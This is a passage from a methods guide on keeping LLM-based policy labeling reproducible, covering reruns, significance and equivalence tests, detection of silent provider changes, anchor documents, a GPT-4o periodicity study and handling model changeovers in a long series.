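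Spreading the draws over several hours or days is also better, because requests sent in the same second may run under similar server load, perhaps even in the same batch, and so look more consistent than requests sent at different times. The group should include a few policies that nobody disputes. If one of them got five clear yes answers before and now gets five no answers, the setup or the model is probably at fault, and the rerun provides little evidence about the company that complained.

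Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the environment when rerunning an agent, for example by returning the recorded result of each tool call instead of making the call again. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If it searches for "external audit" where the original agent searched for "outside audit", the log has no result to return. The group can then stop the rerun and note where it diverged, or test each model call separately by sending the exact context from the log. Testing calls separately shows how much each decision varies, but not where a whole run would have ended.

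### When the provider has retired the snapshot

If the snapshot was an open-weight model, the group may be able to find another host or run the weights itself, though perhaps not with the same engine or quantization.

If the provider never released the weights, nobody outside the company can repeat the reading. The group can still re-analyse the stored outputs or try the prompt on another model, though trying another model tests only the conclusion. If a script switches to the general model name when the dated one fails, the model can change without anyone noticing, so the script should stop with an error instead.

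When the provider announces the retirement date, the group can choose the policies that matter most and collect at least 50 more draws for each before then. Once the model is retired, the saved draws will be the only evidence of how its answers varied, and the original five are too few for most comparisons.

### Comparing texts and labels

For texts, the simplest measure is the share of pairs of runs whose texts match exactly. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and if nine texts are identical and one differs, 36 of the pairs match, or 80%. The number of different texts is harder to compare between studies because it tends to rise with the number of runs. Two runs can produce at most two different texts, however unstable the model is.

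For labels, the group runs the same parser on both sets of outputs and lists every policy whose majority label changed. A single agreement figure can mislead if one label is rare. If a model ignored the policies and answered yes at random 10% of the time, two of its runs would still agree on 82% of the labels, nearly always on no. The group should therefore report agreement separately for the policies originally labeled yes.

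### Comparing distributions

The company's policy got five yes answers out of five in the original reading and three out of five in the rerun. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a result at least this unlikely if nothing had changed. If both sets come from the same distribution, the two no answers are equally likely to be any of the 45 possible pairs among the ten draws. In 10 of those pairs, both are in the rerun, as happened here. In another 10, both are in the original set, which would have been just as unlikely. The two-sided p-value is therefore 20/45, or 0.44, so a difference like this would be unremarkable even if the model were exactly the same.

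With more draws, a smaller difference can be much stronger evidence:

| Original | Rerun | Difference | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes out of 5 | 3 out of 5 | 40 points | 0.44 |
| 50 out of 50 | 40 out of 50 | 20 points | 0.001 |
| 5 out of 5 | 40 out of 50 | 20 points | 0.57 |

The last row shows why extra draws from the old snapshot are valuable. Adding 45 draws only to the rerun doesn't help, because the five original answers are compatible with too many explanations. The share of yes answers in the rerun would have to fall to 44%, or 22 out of 50, before the p-value dropped below the usual threshold of 0.05.

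A p-value of 0.001 does not identify the cause of the difference, nor is it the probability that the model is unchanged.

The test assumes that the draws are independent, so answers from a response cache or repeated seeds invalidate it. The threshold must also account for the number of tests. If the group tests all 40 policies at 0.05, it may get a false alarm or two even if nothing has changed. Dividing the threshold by 40 gives 0.00125, which the 50-against-40 result barely passes with a p-value of 0.0012. The group should choose the number of draws and the threshold before it sees any answers, because someone who keeps adding draws until the p-value falls below 0.05 will find a difference too often.

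### Showing that two sets of answers are the same

A p-value of 0.44 leaves open whether the model's behavior has changed. With five yes answers out of five, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 100%, and with three out of five, anywhere from 15% to 95% (both at 95% confidence). The results fit both an unchanged model and one whose share of yes answers has fallen from 95% to 30%.

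To argue that two sets are the same, the group first has to decide how large a difference it would consider unimportant, say 10 percentage points. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two shares:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.645 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of yes answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of draws. If the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points, the group can treat the two distributions as equivalent for its purpose. This is an *equivalence test*, and a 90% interval gives a 5% risk of wrongly declaring two sets equivalent.

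Suppose the original run and the rerun each have 40 yes answers out of 50. The shares are identical, but the interval is −13 to +13 points, so the group can't rule out a difference of more than 10 points. With 400 out of 500 and 395 out of 500, the shares differ by one point, but the interval is only about −3 to +5, so the test succeeds. The formula is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same, as with 50 out of 50, and the group should use an exact method for such cases.

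Establishing equivalence takes many draws. If a model's true share of yes answers is 80% and has not changed, the group needs about 275 draws in each run for an 80% chance of passing the test. For all 40 policies, the rerun alone would take 11,000 calls, more than the project makes in a year. The group could run the full test on the few policies that someone disputes and publish the interval for the rest, so that readers can see how large a change the rerun might have missed.

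## Keeping a series over months

A year of weekly readings can show when a company's label changed. To explain the change, the group has to consider everything between the policy and the label: the document, the prompt, the parser, the model, and the *serving* (the hardware and software the provider uses to run the model). With dated records, an analyst can check these one at a time.

| Possible change | What the records show | How to test it |
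|---|---|---|
| Document | A new digest for the extracted text | Read the old text again with the current setup |
| Prompt | A new template version, or different text around the policy | Send both prompts with the same policy |
| Parser | A new parser version | Run the old parser on the new outputs |
| Model | A new model name in the response | Have both models read the same texts |
| Serving | Perhaps a new system fingerprint, often nothing | Compare readings of texts that have not changed |

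### Changes under an unchanged name

Serving is the hardest to check because a provider can change its servers without telling anyone. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a team that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. But the provider can point that name at a new version, so the model itself may have changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper's suspected cause is a silent change to the servers, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation between draws.

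Other evidence points to stability. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, had GPT-4 label texts for 14 social science tasks in April 2023 and again in November. Average accuracy rose by only 0.007, though the study of ChatGPT's behavior found large changes on other tasks that year. Individual labels could still have changed in opposite directions, leaving the average almost the same.

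Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes more systematically. Their program sends the letter "x" and requests one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages each token's log probability over several requests and measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier period. It then repeatedly shuffles the requests between the two periods to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one additional training step.

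The team checked 189 hosted endpoints (a model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. The rate at Chutes was 0.8. A year-long series on one endpoint could therefore easily include such a change.

Hourly checks of one endpoint cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so the policy group could use them as an alarm. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts, return the necessary probabilities. An alarm also doesn't show whether the cause was new weights or a new GPU, or whether any labels would change. To find out whether labels would change, the group needs readings of its own documents.

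### Designing the series

The script should run at the same time each week, by a clock that ignores daylight saving time, so that any effect of the time of day on the answers is roughly the same every week. When a run fails, the group should leave a gap and record the reason. If the group saved that week's policies, it can read them later and mark the readings as late.

*Repeated draws* show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan calls a comparison of an unchanged model with itself a *null test*. The group can do one in the first week by reading all 40 policies twice. If the majority label changes for two companies between readings, a change for two companies between weeks is unremarkable. When Kaplan applied the method to two small open-weight models, most of the noise came from the models' own answers, not from the second model that graded them. Asking more questions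 therefore improved precision more than a better grader would have.

More draws don't make up for having few documents. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) made 1.35 million calls about 20 moral dilemmas but calculated the uncertainty of the results from the number of dilemmas. Likewise, 50 draws per policy would give the group precise readings of these 40 policies but little more information about companies in general.

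An *anchor document* is a text that the group keeps unchanged and rereads at every date. The document and its processing stay the same, so a shift in its readings must come from the model, the serving, the prompt, the parser or chance. Borderline texts are the most sensitive anchors, because a small change in the logits moves a near-tie much more than a clear answer.

The group might choose 12 borderline texts, plus one clear yes and one clear no to catch a broken parser or prompt. Drawing five answers for each text adds 70 calls to the weekly 200, and 60 of those 70 are for the borderline texts. If about half of the 60 answers are yes, the group has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 26 percentage points between two single weeks, or 13 points between two four-week periods. For example, the yes answers might fall from 130 of 240 in one four-week period to 96 of 240 in the next. If nothing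 had changed, a gap this large would occur about twice in 1,000 comparisons. If the prompt, the parser and the reported model name stayed the same, the likely explanation is a hidden change at the provider.

The anchors should include several kinds of difficulty, such as optional audits, internal audits and audits of only one department. In an early version of Kaplan's test, the overall score over seven kinds of behavior stayed the same even though two of them had clearly changed. Similarly, a model might become stricter about the word "may" and more lenient about internal audits, and the average over all the anchors would hide both changes. The group should keep some anchors unpublished so that later models are less likely to have trained on them.

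Stable anchors do not show that the readings are right. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change is one the grader can't detect. The same applies to a model that reads policies. A model that always mistakes "may invite outside experts" for a commitment can still get the trend right for the other companies, but it will miss the change if one of them weakens "will" to "may".

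The group also needs a *log of changes* to the script, prompt, parser and settings, with the date and reason for each. The group should make one change at a time and, if a change affects the model's input or settings, read the anchors under both versions. Storing the records by date makes it easy to find the weeks before and after a change.

Changes to the reasoning setting belong in this log too. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were no worse than after training on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share rose. A group that turned reasoning off halfway through a series to save money might therefore see a sudden shift in the answers, even though the underlying change had built up over months.

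The last part of the design is an *overlap period* before any change of model, in which the old and new models read the same texts. It has to start before the provider retires the old model.

### Testing GPT-4o every three hours

Researchers usually assume that a model snapshot with fixed settings performs equally well at any hour. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) tested this on gpt-4o-2024-08-06. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, a program sent the model the same physics problem ten times every three hours at temperature 1 and collected 6,930 answers. The problem, from the German Physics Olympiad, has four statements, only one of them correct, about how long two batteries can light two bulbs in different circuits. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly selected or left out, and its mean score was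 0.632 out of 1.

The scores showed no significant upward or downward drift over the three months. Tschisgale and Wulff then used *Fourier analysis*, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and estimates how much of the variation each wave accounts for. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to these waves. Combined, the waves would vary the expected score over a range of 0.139.

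No significant wave had a period of 24 hours. The paper explains this with a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces waves of 21 and 28 hours instead of 24. The observed wave of 21.0 hours fits well, but the other, at 30.9 hours, does not, which the paper attributes to the limited precision of the analysis.

The significance test was too lenient for the number of frequencies tested. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and, for each frequency, set the threshold at the level that only 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. But the analysis covers about 88 frequencies, so about four should pass by chance in a series with no rhythm. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass 28% of the time, but neighboring frequencies are related, so this is only a rough estimate. A stricter test would set a single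 threshold using the highest peak at any frequency in each shuffled series.

The published numbers also give reason to doubt the size of the effect. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so even if the model never changed, averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of about 0.260² / 10, or 0.0068. The six waves have a combined power of 0.00139, which is 20.3% of the total variance, so the total is about 0.0069. Ordinary variation between answers can therefore explain nearly all of the total. If a fifth of the variance came from real rhythms, the total would be about 0.0083.

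A smaller rhythm may still exist. The data are public, so another team could fit the six waves to the first half of the series and check whether they predict the second half.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that a busy provider might send requests to a compressed version of the model, but they did not observe OpenAI's servers. They propose repeating the test with other providers and with a model on a private computer, where other users' traffic could not affect it. They used only one model and one problem, which they chose because GPT-4o sometimes got it wrong. Results would probably vary less for a policy with an obvious answer.

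They recommend spreading measurements evenly over a full week, with at least one each day. The policy group can come close to this at no extra cost by saving each policy on Monday and sending one draw each weekday, at a different hour each day but on the same schedule every week. Two more draws would cover the weekend.

The study also shows how to handle missing data in a long series. A technical fault left nine of the 702 time points missing, and the team replaced them with the overall mean. This makes little difference among 702 points, but in a series of 52 weeks it could hide the week in which something changed.

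### What a new model can do to a series

A series that runs for years will usually continue after its first model is retired. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, describe the problem as relying on an annotator that can be retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that reporting the exact model, date and prompts does not solve it.

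A working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) shows how much can depend on the model. Economists often ask a language model to rate how far AI could affect the tasks in each occupation. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three models apply the most widely used rubric to identical tasks. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold, and agreement was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which also counts the original GPT-4 among the models, gives the range as 14% to 51% of an average job's tasks. For economists themselves, exposure was 10% according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude, as reported in the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

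The choice of model also affected the conclusions about employment. Counties with more exposed jobs had a significant fall in employment under some models' ratings, but under others the estimate was positive and not significant, which is compatible with no effect. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin in IZA World of Labor, describes this as a reversal from losses to gains, which is a stronger claim than the working paper's abstract supports.

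"Exposure" is a vague idea, and the models may have interpreted it differently. Whether a policy commits a company to an outside audit is a narrower question, so two models should disagree less. But the group can't know this without testing both on the same texts. Yin and colleagues warn that rerunning an old rubric with a new model produces systematically different scores. If the group switched models without this test, it could report that difference as a change in the companies' behavior.

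### A changeover with 40 policies

Suppose the provider announces in January that it will retire the group's model at the end of April. The group freezes the texts of the 40 policies that week, and runs both models on the frozen texts. In April it also runs the new model on the current texts. The table shows how many policies have a majority of yes answers.

| | Frozen texts from January | Current texts in April |
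|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 | Not yet read |
| New model | 15 | 17 |

A group that looked only at its published series would see a rise from 12 to 17. The frozen texts make it possible to split this rise:

17 − 12 = (15 − 12) + (17 − 15) = 3 + 2

Three of the five additional commitments come from the new model, since they appeared when it was run on the same documents. The other two appeared when only the documents changed, so the model can't account for them.

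Before relying on these numbers, the group should check that the parser can handle the new model's answers. *Test Before You Deploy* compared several versions of Claude and found that some added explanations when prompted for code only, while Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A parser that accepts only a bare "yes" would reject such answers.

A model may also favor the word "yes" or "no". Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, and also varied which answer came first in the prompt. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly toward "no" on both questions. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned the most toward "yes" of the models tested. The experiment used moral dilemmas, so the effect on policies may be smaller. The group can check by also asking, "Does this document leave its author free not to have an outside audit?" If the new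 model answers "yes" more often to both questions, part of the rise comes from a preference for the word.

The difference of three is also small enough that it could be partly due to chance. Running the old model on the frozen texts again would take 200 calls. If the second run produced 14 yes labels instead of 12, the group could not attribute the whole difference to the new model.

The totals also show only the net change. The new model may have accepted five policies that the old one rejected, and rejected two that the old one accepted. The group should list all seven companies and read their policies.

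### When the split fails

The calculation assumes the new model would add three yes labels to any set of texts. This assumption fails if the revised policies contain wording that the models treat differently. Suppose two companies adopt the phrase "independent assurance" between January and April, and only the new model counts it as an outside audit. The rise of two then depends on both the documents and the model.

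The group can test for this by having the old model read the current texts, which fills the empty cell in the table. Three possible results lead to different conclusions:

| Old model's count on current texts | Documents' effect, measured with the old and new model | Model's effect, measured on frozen and current texts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| 12 | 0 and 2 | 3 and 5 |
| 16 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

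If the count is 14, both ways of calculating give the same answer, and the split into three and two holds for the totals. If the count is 12, the old model found no net change in the documents, and the models now disagree about five policies instead of three. If the count is 16, the companies' revisions removed some of the wording on which the models disagreed. When the two methods give different answers, calculation can't show which is right, so the group should report both results and have a person read the revised policies.

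This test is possible only while the old model is available, and it needs enough revised texts. If each of the 40 companies revises its policy twice a year, a 12-week overlap will include about 18 revisions. Running both models for that long takes 2,400 additional calls. If the old model is no longer available, the group can still use the digests to find the policies that changed and have a person read the old and new versions.

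### Splicing, rereading or publishing both

After the changeover, the group has a series from the old model and the start of one from the new model. It can join them, replace the old readings, or publish both series.

| | What the group does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | Adjusts the new totals to the old model's level | Leaves published figures unchanged | Assumes that the models always differ by the same amount |
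| Rereading | Has the new model read all the stored documents | Uses one model for the whole series | The new model may know about later events |
| Publishing both | Shows the old series beside the reread one | Readers can see which trends depend on the model | Readers get two numbers for the same week |

*Splicing* takes the least work. The new model found 15 commitments in the frozen texts where the old one found 12, so the group subtracts three from the new model's later totals, and April's 17 becomes 14. It could instead multiply by 12/15, which gives 13.6. These results are close, but if the new model later finds 30 commitments, subtracting gives 27 and multiplying gives 24. The frozen texts don't show which method is better, and neither corrects the labels for individual companies.

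The errors also accumulate. If the adjustment at each changeover is uncertain by two companies in either direction, the uncertainty after three changeovers is about 3.5 companies, assuming the errors are independent. Over several years, the accumulated uncertainty could be as large as the trend the group wants to measure.

*Rereading* avoids these adjustments. The project's store holds about 120 different texts from the first year, so five draws of each take only 600 calls. The group can then use the digests to match each new reading to the weeks when its text was current. The new readings should go into new records beside the old ones.

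A newer model may know about events that happened after a company wrote its policy. Suppose a policy from September 2026 contains no commitment, but in December the company hires an outside auditor and newspapers report it. A model trained on those reports might answer yes about the September text. It would be less likely to have such knowledge about the latest policies. If many companies hired auditors later, the early readings would be too high and the increase would look smaller than it was.

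Well-known documents carry the greatest risk. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) asked models to recite the instructions for economics experiments. The models generally recited the instructions for classic experiments perfectly but could not reproduce those for a less famous one. To reduce this problem in their own study, Pangakis and Wolken used datasets from password-protected archives, which were less likely to be in GPT-4's training data.

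The policy group can check for hindsight in two ways. It can ask the new model about each company's audits without supplying the policy, to see what the model already knows. It can also replace the company's name and any dates with placeholders, have the model read the policy again and compare the labels. If labels change mainly for companies whose later audits were in the news, hindsight is a likely cause. This comparison may miss some cases because the model might recognize a famous company from the rest of the text.

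*Publishing both* is the best choice for most projects. If the hindsight tests find no serious problem, the group can use the reread series for long-term trends. The old series remains the record of what the group reported at the time. On a chart, the old model's line should continue to the end of the overlap period, and the new model's line should cover the whole series. If both lines rise, the trend does not depend on which of the two models is used. If only one rises, the group should read the policies on which the models disagree before it reports any change.
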